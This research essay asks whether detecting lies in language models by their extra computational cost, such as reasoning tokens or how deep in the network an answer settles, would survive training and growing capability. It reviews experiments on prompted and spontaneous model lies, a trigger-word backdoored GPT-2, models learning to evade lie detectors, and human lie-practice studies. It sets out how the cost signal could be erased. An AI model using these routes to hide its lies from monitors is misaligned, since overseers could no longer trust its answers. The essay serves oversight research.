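# Whether cost-based deception detection survives optimization pressure and growing capability

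## The argument that lie costs will disappear

A cost-based lie detector flags an answer as a possible lie when it took more work to produce than a truthful one should have. The idea comes from psychologists who study deception in people and assume that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, a study of lying and cheating, explains that they assume this because people report that lying takes more effort, answer more slowly when they lie, and show more activity in brain regions associated with cognitive control. Researchers now look for similar traces in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An overseer who cannot tell whether a model's answer is true might still notice that it took a suspicious amount of work to produce.

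The main objection is that a model can get better at lying. If training or greater ability removes the extra work that lying takes, the model can still lie, but the detector has nothing left to measure.

### Lies and errors

A lie here is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition, which also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Critics of that requirement point to a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant and does not expect the jury to believe it. The simpler definition, close to one that Don Fallis has defended, counts this witness as a liar. It also suits language models better, because it does not depend on what a model intends.

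On either definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the comrade is somewhere else, and the guards find the man in the cemetery. The prisoner still lied, whereas someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has made an error. A model may use a lot of computation on a hard question and still get it wrong, so honest errors are a likely source of false alarms for any detector that measures effort.

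To apply the definition to a language model, researchers need a way to find out what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first give a model a task that creates an incentive to misstate a fact. Then they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. They treat a stable answer as the model's belief, and count the statement it made in the task as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They leave out obvious role play because it may not trigger genuine deceit.

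That exclusion affects many experiments on lying in models, because they tell the model to lie. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, instructed three models to role-play a liar. It is doubtful whether a model that plays a liar on request is asserting anything, and the effort of playing the part may be mixed up with the effort of lying.

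### Where the extra work would come from

Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, describe three things a human liar does that a truth-teller does not: hold back the truth that comes to mind first, decide to depart from it, and construct something else to say. In their experiments, people saw a coloured square and either named its colour or lied about it. Lying took longer, and the delay grew when participants had two or three false colours to choose from instead of one, which suggests that constructing a lie itself takes time. Contrary to expectation, the delay was larger when the experimenters ordered the lie than when participants chose it. If models resemble people in this respect, experiments with instructed lies will overstate the cost of the lies a model chooses to tell.

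Longer lies also take work to keep consistent. In a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares how a murderer and an innocent person account for the night of the crime. The murderer has to make up details that don't contradict one another, while the innocent person only has to remember.

None of this necessarily applies to language models, but there is some direct evidence that a model builds a lie in extra steps. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told a small model from Meta's Llama family to lie about simple facts such as the capital of Australia. A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and the researchers read off what the model would have predicted at each layer. Wrong candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne appeared at the formatting tokens between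 the question and the reply, before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off part of the processing at those tokens, in roughly the first half of the layers, the model often went back to telling the truth. They found no such pattern when it answered honestly. This is evidence of extra steps but not yet of a measurable cost, because the model processes the formatting tokens whether or not it lies, so lying added no time there.

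### Measuring the cost

A cost signal is a measurable trace of the work behind an answer. The easiest to collect is the number of reasoning tokens, the units of text that many current models write as working before the final answer. Morales and colleagues point out that OpenAI hides the reasoning text from its customers but reports the exact token count. Response time can stand in for the count. In Morales and colleagues' data, the two had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 for models running on a local machine and 0.78 for a model reached over the internet. There is also some evidence that the count reflects effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that the number of tokens an OpenAI model wrote on a problem correlated with the time people spent on it, even after controlling for question length.

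Still, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse proxy for computation and suggests that depth may be a better one. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, worked out how to measure depth. After each layer they convert the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and compare these with the probabilities after the last layer. Write p(l) for the probabilities after layer l, and p(L) for those after the last. The settling depth is then the smallest l for which

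JSD(p(L), p(l)) ≤ g

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and g is a threshold, here 0.5. Tokens that settle only in about the last 15 per cent of layers count as ones the model had to think hard about. On mathematics and science questions, the share of such tokens in an answer had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, against −0.59 for token count.

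Chen and colleagues tested no lies, and it is not obvious that lies settle late. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on two models' internal activations. The classifiers could predict a model's "true" or "false" answer by about the middle of the network, whether or not the instructions were deceptive. This is a reason not to assume that lies settle at a different depth, but it does not rule that out, because a classifier may be able to read an answer well before the model's own predictions settle on it.

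Whatever the signal, the cost gap is the average cost of a lie minus the average cost of a truthful answer to the same question. The gap alone does not determine how well a detector works, because truthful answers vary in cost too. What matters is the separation, written d' ("d-prime") in signal detection theory:

d' = cost gap / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of cost among answers of the same kind, assumed for simplicity to be equal for lies and truths. Suppose lies take 200 more reasoning tokens than truths on average. If σ is 100 tokens, d' is 2 and detection is easy. If σ is 1,000, d' is 0.2 and most lies fall within the normal range of costs for truths. As d' approaches zero, the two cost distributions become nearly identical, so any threshold flags about the same share of truths as lies.

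An overseer who has a truthful answer to the same question can compare the two answers and subtract the effect of the question's difficulty. Without that truthful answer, σ includes all the variation between easy and hard questions. Morales and colleagues found that their models wrote more reasoning tokens when told to lie, but they compared averages over the same 210 questions and did not test whether the token count can identify a single lie.

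### The argument in premises

The case against cost-based detection runs as follows.

1. A cost-based detector works only while there is a cost gap, that is, while d' is above zero.
2. The cost gap comes from how a model produces a lie, and not from the lie's being false.
3. Training and growing capability can change how a model produces its lies.
4. So the cost gap can close while the lying continues.

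Premise 1 is close to a definition. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which has some support from research on people. *When deception becomes easy* (Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) reviews theories on which a simple or well-rehearsed lie can be as easy to tell as the truth, or easier when the truth is hard to recall.

For models, the most direct evidence comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a small study of two copies of GPT-2. One was trained to answer truthfully except after a trigger word, and the other was trained to give the same false answers without any honest training. The study then measured how much of each model's internal activity fell outside its eight strongest patterns. The first copy's figure was 0.076 when it answered truthfully and 0.165 when it answered falsely. The second copy's figure was 0.077, which suggests that falsity alone barely affects the measure.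 Because the study measured activations rather than cost, applying its result to cost signals requires assuming that the higher figure reflects extra work.

The same experiment shows how premise 2 could be challenged. The copy that knew the truth showed the mark, while the second copy was not lying, since it had no true belief to contradict. Perhaps any speaker who knows the truth and says something else has to suppress the truth, and Williams and colleagues treat that suppression as part of every lie. If they are right, and this also applies to models, training could not remove the whole gap without also removing the knowledge that makes the statement a lie. Defenders of the premise can reply that a liar must have the true belief but need not call it to mind. Someone who has given a false birth date for thirty years can probably fill in a form without thinking of the real one. Whether a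 language model can likewise answer one question from a stock of falsehoods while keeping the truth available for others is an empirical question, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

### How training could change the way a model lies

Premise 3 needs some background. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, which don't change during ordinary use. In training by reward, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure (human raters, another model or an automatic check) grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This creates optimization pressure, a push towards whatever scores well, regardless of why. If lies that take little work score slightly better than laborious ones, the weights will drift towards producing the easier lies, even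 if nobody planned it.

Developers often restrain this process with KL regularization, a penalty for straying from an earlier reference model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its outputs have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. With a high β, a model that used to reason at length before lying will tend to go on doing so. But the penalty applies to the text a model writes and not to its activations. Reasoning tokens are text, so a model that cuts them short pays for the change, provided the penalty covers the reasoning. A model whose lies merely settle in an earlier layer pays nothing.

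*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that when a lie detector helped to label the training data, models could learn either to be honest or to evade the detector. That detector used the model's activations, and a cost signal might fare better or worse. Morales and colleagues concede that a sophisticated enough model might learn to manipulate its token count or to write no reasoning at all.

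### Three ways for the gap to close

The simplest form of optimization pressure is a penalty on the computation a model uses. Developers already have a reason to impose one, since reasoning tokens take time and money, and they could also penalize a high reading on the detector itself. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a deceptive program uses computation on plans and checks that do nothing for its performance, so training that favours efficient programs should select against deception. A model under such a penalty might stop lying, or it might learn to lie with less extra computation. In the second case, the gap between lying and honesty should shrink as the penalty grows, and shrink most in the signal that the penalty covers. A penalty on reasoning tokens, for example, might not change how deep in the network an answer settles. Much also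 depends on slack, the amount of wasted effort that training tolerates without selecting against it. Where slack is large, a modest lie cost could persist for a long time.

Preparation in advance is different because the model does the extra work once, during training, and stores the result in its weights. The forum post concedes that memory weakens its own argument for this reason. Carlsmith makes a similar point: a model could store a conclusion such as "do well in training", but it would have to keep checking whether the moment had come to act against its overseers. People also show a smaller delay when they have rehearsed a lie, according to the studies that Williams and colleagues review. If preparation closes the gap, the gap should close on questions that training covered and reopen on follow-ups that it did not. A test of this has to confirm that the model still gives the true answer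 in some neutral setting, because training may otherwise have only taught it an error.

Greater capability could also eliminate lie costs, without a penalty or rehearsal. Carlsmith compares the situation to an adult playing werewolf, a party game in which some players must hide who they are, against children. A model far more capable than its overseers may be able to lie convincingly with no difficulty. If so, the gap between lying and truthful answers should narrow from one generation of models to the next on questions of fixed difficulty, and widen again when the questions get harder. But a stronger model's truthful answers may also take less effort and vary less. If the gap and σ both halve, d' stays the same. Lying itself shows no sign of declining with scale. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that more training computation was associated with higher accuracy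 and, if anything, less honesty.

If the gap vanishes, an overseer could try to find the cause by changing the questions. Unfamiliar questions of the same difficulty should bring the gap back if the model learned its lies in training. If the model has instead become more capable, the questions need to be harder. If neither change restores the gap, a penalty on the signal becomes the more likely explanation.

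### What would count as survival

The argument's conclusion is only that the gap can close. Cost-based detection would survive if the gap stayed large enough, through training and across generations of models, to keep d' useful.

Detection would also survive, though with more work, if the gap between lies and honest answers vanished in routine use but overseers could restore it with harder questions. Interviewers already do something like this with people. Studies that Williams and colleagues cite found it easier to tell liars from truth-tellers after asking them to recall events in reverse order. The detector would then have to be part of an interrogation and could no longer run in the background on every answer.

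The least demanding standard is that the detector still helps at reduced accuracy. Smith and Chughtai (2025) say that a deception detector "with any signal at all" could reduce the risk from deceptive models. A cost-based detector would meet this standard if its d' were small but above zero and overseers knew how small it was. Overseers who kept trusting the readings after d' reached zero would be worse off than if they had never had the detector.

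## How much more a lie costs a language model now

A language model does more work to lie than to tell the truth. How long this difference can last depends on whether it comes from lying itself or from the unusual instruction to lie. Morales and colleagues provide the best evidence on the size of the difference and its source.

### The gap in reasoning tokens

They wrote 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions gave the model a rule and asked it to apply the rule to a case. Others asked about facts, such as how most people define fraud, or about what somebody ought to do. Three models with publicly available weights, Google's Gemma-4-e4b, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered every question at least eleven times in each of three roles. The roles were someone who always says what is true, someone who always says what is false, and someone who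 speaks without regard for either. The researchers told the models to think step by step and then reply with a single letter.

When told to answer truthfully, the models chose the correct option at least 99.9 per cent of the time. When told to lie, they chose a wrong one 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded the answers that didn't follow instructions. Truthful answers took 10.3 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma, 50.9 per cent fewer in GPT-OSS and 68.0 per cent fewer in Qwen. GPT-OSS therefore used about twice as many tokens to lie as to tell the truth, and Qwen about three times as many. These figures compare geometric means, which keep a few very long answers from dominating the average.

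Gemma's figure of 10.3 per cent understates the gap between its truthful answers and its lies, because it covers only answers that came with reasoning. Unlike the other two models, Gemma sometimes answered without reasoning, in 28.4 per cent of its answers as a truth-teller but only 5.8 per cent as a liar, and most of these answers were truthful. If they count as zero tokens, truthful answers used about 30 per cent fewer tokens than lies, by a rough calculation. After adjusting for differences between questions, the odds that Gemma would reason at all were about 23 times as high when it had to lie. An overseer might therefore learn more from whether Gemma reasoned than from how long it reasoned.

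In Gemma, the gap also depended on the type of question. When Gemma did reason, its lies took 22.7 per cent more tokens than its truthful answers on questions about applying a rule, 11.3 per cent more on questions about what someone should do, and about the same number on questions of fact. In GPT-OSS, lies took roughly twice as many tokens as truthful answers on every type. The questions about what someone should do are the least convincing test of lying, because a "lie" there only means rejecting the answer the researchers counted as right.

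Which tokens one counts also matters. Morales and colleagues cite a hackathon report in which GPT-3.5, an older model that does not reason before it answers, wrote shorter answers when it deceived. An answer can be short because the model has little it can safely say, so answer length is a poor measure of the work behind it.

All of these results come from models well below the frontier. The researchers ran compressed versions of Gemma and Qwen on a local machine, and they warn that the gaps may be a different size in larger models.

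### Indifference costs as much as lying

The third role is a version of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Morales and colleagues expected it to use the fewest tokens of the three, because someone who doesn't care what is true has no need to find out. It used about as many tokens as lying in two models and more in the third. The table gives each model's token use relative to its own truthful answers (for Gemma, only where it reasoned) and the share of correct answers in the indifferent role, where random choice would yield 25 per cent.

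| | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for a lie | 1.11 times | 2.04 times | 3.13 times |
| Tokens for an indifferent answer | 1.10 times | 2.07 times | 4.05 times |
| Correct answers when indifferent | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |

The GPT-OSS column presents the main difficulty for cost-based detection. About three quarters of the model's indifferent answers were correct, yet as a group they used as many tokens as its lies. A detector that treated the truth-teller's token counts as normal would probably have flagged many of these correct answers.

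A flaw in the experiment explains part of this. The models had to think carefully about each question and also answer without regard for the truth, and this contradiction came up in some of their reasoning. One GPT-OSS reasoning trace included a question about whether the two instructions conflicted, and Qwen's reasoning included one about whether a bullshitter would answer correctly or "just say something". The models also interpreted the role differently. Gemma picked the correct option less often than chance would, which looks more like lying than indifference, while GPT-OSS mostly still gave truthful answers.

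So the indifferent role does not work as a control for the effort of lying. It does show that a strange instruction can double a model's token count even when the resulting answers are mostly true.

### Where the extra tokens go

Morales and colleagues consider several explanations for the cost of lying, and the reasoning traces contain examples of each. They did not count how often each occurred, so the examples show only that each does occur.

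One explanation is that the model has to find the truth and then suppress it. GPT-OSS, for instance, would work out that the correct answer was D and then rule D out. A liar also has to choose among several wrong answers, and these questions had three wrong answers and only one right one. Sometimes a model picked arbitrarily, but in one case Qwen reasoned that a liar should prefer a wrong answer that sounds plausible. That reasoning comes closest to actual deceit of all the extra work in the traces, because the model is considering what someone else will believe.

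The other explanations have less to do with falsehood. A model may use tokens working out what its role requires. Qwen's reasoning included the question of whether the instruction to lie applied to its choice of answer or only to the character it was playing, and Gemma sometimes checked a finished answer against the role before giving it. A model may also use extra reasoning to reconcile the instruction to lie with its training to be honest. At one point, Qwen's reasoning described the instruction as a possible test of whether it would break its safety guidelines.

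The indifferent role is evidence that suppressing the truth and choosing a falsehood don't account for all the extra tokens. GPT-OSS mostly gave the correct answer in that role, so it had no truth to suppress and no falsehood to choose, but it still used twice as many tokens. Working out an odd role would explain this. So would departing from an honest habit, since speaking without regard for the truth also violates that habit. Gemma's lies on factual questions took hardly more tokens than the truth, which also suggests that suppression and choice can take few extra tokens. In one answer, it identified the true option, noted that a liar must choose another, and moved on.

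Testing the model on an odd but honest task would help separate these explanations. For example, the model could reply with the letter after the correct one, to a user who knows the code. It would have to hold back the obvious answer, but it would deceive nobody. If this takes as many extra tokens as lying does, the extra tokens are weak evidence of deception. Using questions with only two options would also mean that the model doesn't have to choose among false answers. Morales and colleagues leave such comparisons to later work.

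### If lying were the habit

The explanations differ most in what they predict for a model that lies routinely. As a simplification, suppose the sources of extra work add up:

cost gap = s + c + r + h

Here, s is the cost of finding and suppressing the truth, c the cost of choosing a falsehood, r the cost of working out the role, and h the cost of departing from a trained habit of honesty.

Now suppose training has made false answers the model's normal response on some topic. The model needs no instruction to lie, so it has no role to work out and r falls to zero. It also has no honest habit to overcome on that topic, so h falls to zero too, and may even turn negative because telling the truth is now the departure from habit. If r and h account for most of the gap that Morales and colleagues measured, the gap should vanish in such a model and could reverse.

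That leaves s and c. A model with a general habit of lying would still incur the cost of choosing a falsehood, but a model that has stored a particular false answer would not, since it no longer has to pick one. The cost of suppression would remain for as long as the model recalls the truth before it lies. A model that lies habitually could therefore show no gap at all, even though Qwen shows a threefold gap today, so experiments on models trained to lie are a much better test than experiments on models playing a part.

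In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend owning up or staying silent, either at once or after reasoning for a set number of sentences. Even without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

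The honest recommendations were also more stable. Rephrasing the dilemmas, having the models answer again, and adding random noise to their activations each reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. In another test, the researchers took a Gemma model's internal states at the end of two reasoning traces that had led to the same choice, and moved gradually from one state to the other. The model kept its choice along all 192 paths between honest traces, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that honesty is the more stable default, and that deceptive answers occupy smaller and more fragile regions of the model's internal space.

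This fits the habit explanation, but it is evidence about a default, not about how hard it is to depart from that default. The models recommended deception to someone else rather than lying themselves. Yuan and colleagues also studied only models that had already been trained from raw text predictors into assistants, and they leave open whether that training makes deception fragile. If it does, different training could presumably make honesty the fragile option.

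Reasoning length is also hard to use as a sign of deception because two experiments linked it to lying in opposite directions. In Morales and colleagues' experiment, the instruction determined whether the model would lie, and lying took more reasoning. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model made its own choice, and more reasoning made deception less likely. A long trace might therefore point towards honesty when a model decides for itself whether to be honest. The content of the trace may not help much either. Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict Gemma's choice from its reasoning, with the decision removed. It recognized about 97 per cent of the traces that ended in honesty, but did no better than chance on those that ended in deception.

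### Lies that nobody asked for

A model that lies without being told to has no role to work out, so any gap that remains must have another source. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which models sometimes misreported their own actions without instruction. In a further analysis of four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, they found longer reasoning before the misreports. They suggest that training for honesty may conflict with training to reason well, which is close to the habit explanation.

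This is the most relevant evidence on lies outside role play, but it is weak. Taylor and Bergen did the analysis after the fact, and because the models chose when to misreport, lying may not have required the extra reasoning. A model that thinks for longer may be more likely to notice that misreporting would benefit it. Morales and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models wrote longer reasoning when they left out something that had influenced their answer, but the same doubt applies to that work.

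Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles about who can contact whom. A typical puzzle lists a chain of people with one link missing and asks whether the first person can reach the last. The correct answer is no. A shorter follow-up question depends on the same missing link. If the model gets the long puzzle wrong and the short one right, Wu and colleagues count the first answer as contradicting what the model believes.

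A large Qwen model reasoned less when it gave these contradictory answers than it did on average for the same puzzles. The reduction ranged from 3 to 78 per cent across all four puzzle sizes and both wordings reported. In one trace, the model added an invented link to a list of real ones and reached its false answer in 3,130 characters, then used 19,033 characters to answer the easier follow-up correctly. A smaller Qwen model's reasoning was 13 to 100 per cent longer when it answered wrongly, but that comparison did not separate lies from mistakes. Wu and colleagues interpret both results as signs of greater cognitive load, which is hard to reconcile with the large model's shorter reasoning.

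Probably few of these answers were lies. A model that skips a step in a chain of eighty names and later gets a shorter version right may only have been careless. But an overseer can't tell carelessness from deceit from token counts alone, and the invented link shows how few tokens a false answer can take when the model makes up a fact instead of looking for it. A detector that flags only unusually long reasoning would miss answers like that one.

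### Traces inside the network

Counting reasoning tokens is only one way to measure the extra computation in a lie, and it would miss the extra steps that Huan and colleagues found before the reply had begun. The main alternative is to measure depth, meaning how many layers a model needs to approach its final prediction. An early study, *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* (Dombrowski and Corlouer, 2024), found that models' layer-by-layer predictions approached their final form earlier when the models told the truth than when they lied. The models also spread their probabilities over more candidates when lying.

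This is direct evidence that a model can settle on a lie later in the network than on the truth, but the number of possible lies may account for much of the delay. A sentence such as "Water is made of hydrogen and" has one true ending and many false ones, so a model that has to end it falsely has more candidates to choose from until late in the network. The classifiers described earlier had only two options to distinguish, "true" and "false", and could read the answer by about the middle of the network whether or not the model was lying. If the number of options causes the delay, the delay should disappear when the model already has a particular falsehood prepared.

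Nyoma measured something similar in the GPT-2 copy that lies after a trigger word. In the upper layers, the copy's leading guess changed more often when it lied than when it told the truth. The number of changes separated the two with an AUC of 0.92. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

The habit explanation can still account for the trace left by this copy's lies, even though the copy was trained to lie. It was also trained to tell the truth whenever the trigger was absent, so lying remained the exception. The trigger is also a confound, because it adds an unusual word to the prompt, and the copy that learned only false answers saw no such word. Neither copy is a model that knows the truth and routinely lies, which is the case that matters most.

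Most of Nyoma's other results use the activation measure described earlier, which may or may not reflect cost. In three modern models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the measure was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for role-played lies as for truthful answers to the same questions, and the lie scored higher on every question. However, the role-play prompts were longer, and the measure rises with text length, so Nyoma padded one model's honest prompts with repeated filler until the lengths matched. Padding raised the honest figure from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, so length explained about a quarter of the gap. All 20 lies still scored higher than the matching truthful answers. But the filler gave the model nothing to interpret, so the padding controls for length but not for the work of understanding a role.

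Uncertainty can also raise the measure. In the smallest of these models, answers it made up because it did not know the truth scored 0.208, compared with 0.176 for honest answers. But in the two larger models, lies scored clearly higher than made-up answers.

Nyoma also tried a bluffing game in which two of the models had to mislead the user but could invent their own lies. Every lie again scored higher than a truthful answer about the same fact. Telling the models to make their lies sound natural did not help them escape detection. Their scores rose, although the extra instruction made the prompt longer and this comparison had no padding. This was the only attempt at evasion in any of these experiments, and it was a mild one, because the models did not see their scores and gained nothing by lowering them. Nyoma leaves open whether training a model to reduce its own score would work, and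 Morales and colleagues did not test their token counts against a model trying to keep them low.

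## What practice does to the cost of lying in people

None of the experiments so far rewarded a model for reducing the cost of its lies. Psychologists have tried something close to this with people, having them practise lies and sometimes telling them to lie faster. They usually measure cost by response time, so their results show fairly directly whether the cost gap between lying and telling the truth can close while people keep lying. A few dozen repetitions seem to make a particular lie almost as quick as the truth. There is much less evidence that practice lowers the cost of lying in general.

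### Early studies found little effect

Two studies from 2005 suggested that the cost of lying persists despite practice. Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu asked people to memorize a list of words, then showed them these words mixed with others and asked which ones they recognized. The participants answered truthfully in some blocks of questions and falsely in others. Practice did not remove the extra work of lying, measured by either behaviour or brain activity. The researchers thought it unlikely that the difficulty would ever disappear entirely, "even after thousands of trials of practice". Vendemia, Buzan and Green showed people true and false statements about themselves over three sessions, and the colour of each statement told them whether to lie. The extra time people took to lie did not shrink with practice, although the difference in errors between lies and truthful answers did.

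Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, object that neither study consistently trained anyone to lie. Johnson's participants switched at random between blocks of lying and blocks of truth-telling, so each block could undo the training from the last. Vendemia's participants lied half the time, so they practised telling the truth as much as lying. If practice speeds up both equally, the gap between them stays the same. Something like this may have happened in Johnson's study, where practice made the lies faster but the difference from the truth remained, as Hu, Chen and Fu (2012) note in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*.

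The objection is a good one if the liar is a suspect who tells the same false story to the police, a lawyer and a judge. It is weaker if the liar tells an occasional lie among many honest answers, because that person keeps practising the truth as well. The 2005 results may still be the better guide to the second kind of liar.

### What happens when people lie most of the time

Verschuere and colleagues (2011) varied how often people lied. People who lied in 75 per cent of their answers showed almost no gap in cost between lying and telling the truth, while those who lied in only 25 per cent showed a larger gap than usual. The researchers measured the gap only while people were lying at these rates, so they could not tell whether practice had a lasting effect.

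The 2012 experiment added measurements before and after training. Van Bockstaele and colleagues asked 42 students yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, such as whether they had drunk any water. The colour of the answer labels told the students whether to lie. The questions were split into a mixed set and a drilled set of 36 each. During training, all three groups lied half the time on the mixed set. On the drilled set, one group always lied, one always told the truth, and a control group lied half the time. Before and after training, every group lied half the time on both sets.

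The table shows how many milliseconds longer a lie took than a truthful answer, with the standard deviation across the 14 people in each group in brackets.

| | Group that lied often | Control group | Group that told the truth often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions, before training | 222 (217) | 148 (242) | 163 (176) |
| Mixed questions, during training | 53 (245) | 145 (123) | 239 (146) |
| Mixed questions, after training | 180 (238) | 171 (195) | 127 (231) |
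| Drilled questions, before training | 111 (188) | 226 (230) | 189 (102) |
| Drilled questions, after training | 24 (296) | 131 (156) | 269 (199) |

On the mixed questions, the extra time needed to lie fell by three quarters while the group practising lying was lying often, then mostly came back once that group returned to lying half the time. After training, the three groups no longer differed significantly on these questions, but they did on the practised ones. There, lies took 24 ms longer than the truth in the group that had practised lying, compared with 269 ms in the group that had practised telling the truth. Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that practice has a lasting effect, but only on the questions practised.

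The 24 ms figure is very uncertain. With 14 people and a standard deviation of 296 ms, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −150 to 195 ms. Also, before any training, the group that went on to practise lying had a gap of only 111 ms on the drilled questions, about half the control group's. Chance can easily produce such a difference in groups this small, but the difference makes the later figures hard to interpret.

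Compared with each group's own starting point, however, the gap fell by 87 ms in the group drilled in lying and by 95 ms in the control group, and rose by 80 ms in the group drilled in telling the truth. People who had practised only lies on these questions therefore improved no more than people who had practised lies and truths equally. Much of the difference between the groups after training arose because the group drilled in telling the truth had become worse at lying. The changes did not differ significantly between the groups for response times (p = 0.11), but they did for errors. The experiment supports the claim that a person's history with a question affects the cost of lying about it, but it is weak evidence that practising a lie removes that cost.

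It also doesn't show what would happen with new questions. The advantage from drilling failed to carry over to the mixed questions, but the students had answered those just as often as the drilled ones, lying half the time and telling the truth the other half. The students in the lying group also told each drilled lie only about six times during training. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that training over several days might have a broader effect.

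If the gaps between lying and truth-telling times follow a normal curve, the standard deviations imply that about 15 per cent of the lying group would have been at least as fast at lying as at telling the truth on the mixed questions before training. The figure would be about 47 per cent on the drilled questions after training. Some of this spread is measurement noise, but that noise would also affect an examiner judging one suspect.

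### Faster lies or slower truths

A gap can close because lies become faster or because truthful answers become slower. In 2015, Van Bockstaele and colleagues reported two further experiments that help separate these possibilities, although they designed them to answer another question. They suspected that part of the effect of frequent lying came from switching. People answer more slowly when they switch tasks, and someone who lies most of the time usually has to switch from lying to give a truthful answer.

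In the first experiment, with 121 students, lies and truths strictly alternated on the questions that counted, so every group switched between them equally often. How often a group lied no longer affected how much lying slowed its responses. Lies took 88 ms longer than truths in the group that lied often, 95 ms longer in the control group and 57 ms longer in the group that told the truth often. The frequency of lying still affected errors. Lying added 1.5 percentage points of errors in the group that lied often and 7.2 in the group that told the truth often.

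In the second experiment, 68 students saw the word "LIE" or "TRUTH" for one second before half of the questions. Without this cue, the frequent liars had a gap of 16 ms, compared with 197 ms in the control group and 311 ms among the frequent truth-tellers. With the cue, the frequent liars' gap rose to 166 ms, and the three groups no longer differed.

Without a cue, frequent liars and frequent truth-tellers took about the same time to lie (1,607 and 1,578 ms), but frequent liars took much longer to tell the truth (1,590 ms, compared with 1,267 ms). The frequent liars' gap was smaller than the control group's, about half because they lied faster and half because they told the truth more slowly. A cue given one second ahead hardly changed how fast they lied, but knowing that the truth was wanted sped up their truthful answers by 158 ms, which restored most of the usual difference.

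If practice has made lies faster, a cost-based detector will miss them. If it has made truthful answers slower, the detector may still flag the lies, but it will also flag honest answers. Van Bockstaele and colleagues therefore expect practised liars to produce mostly inconclusive results on such tests, and few false acquittals.

### When people try to lie faster

Hu and colleagues gave people a reason to close the gap between lying and answering honestly. Their 48 participants saw names, dates and towns on a screen, some of which were their own, and pressed a key for "self" or "other". They answered honestly in one block and pretended to be someone else in another, then repeated both blocks.

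Sixteen people spent the time between the two rounds on an unrelated visual task, and their gap did not change. Another sixteen saw their own response times and errors, learned that these could give away a lie, and were told to lie faster and more accurately. Their gap fell from 112 to 63 ms. The last sixteen got the same feedback and instructions, then told each lie 45 times over three practice blocks. Their gap fell from 109 to 16 ms, which was no longer significantly different from zero. Their accuracy did not fall, so they had not simply become careless.

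This is better evidence than the 2012 experiment that practice can nearly remove the cost of lying, because the groups started with almost identical gaps and the final figure is more precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −7 to 39 ms. Lying may still have taken slightly longer than telling the truth, and the groups were still small. But the participants clearly still knew their own names and birthdays, and they lied about them almost as quickly as they told the truth.

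The instructions alone, without extra practice, removed almost half the gap. This is the nearest human counterpart to optimization pressure on a cost signal, because the participants knew what the test measured and tried to beat it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the intention to beat the test is essential. In an earlier experiment on a related test, repetition without that intention made no significant difference, and Johnson's participants had no such goal either. The experiment cannot settle this, because everyone who practised also received the instructions.

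It is also unclear whether the skill would transfer to new lies, because Hu and colleagues tested participants only on the handful they had practised.

A prepared story may even make the truth harder to tell than the lie. In *Lying upside-down*, Foerster, Wirth and colleagues (2017) gave people a false alibi to cover a mission they had carried out. According to a summary by Alex Fradera for the British Psychological Society, truthful answers about the mission were then slower than lies. The alibi may have weakened people's memory of what happened, or it may have become the first thing to come to mind. In either case, a detector that treats slow answers as lies would flag the truthful ones.

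### Whether the skill carries over to other lies

If lying takes extra effort because the liar must hold back a ready response, then practice at holding back any ready response might make lying easier. Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) tested this with 64 students in *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*. The students judged simple statements such as "Bees produce ricotta", lying or telling the truth as instructed. Between two rounds of this, one group did 150 trials of pressing the key on the opposite side from where a square appeared. The extra time this group took to lie fell from 584 to 392 ms.

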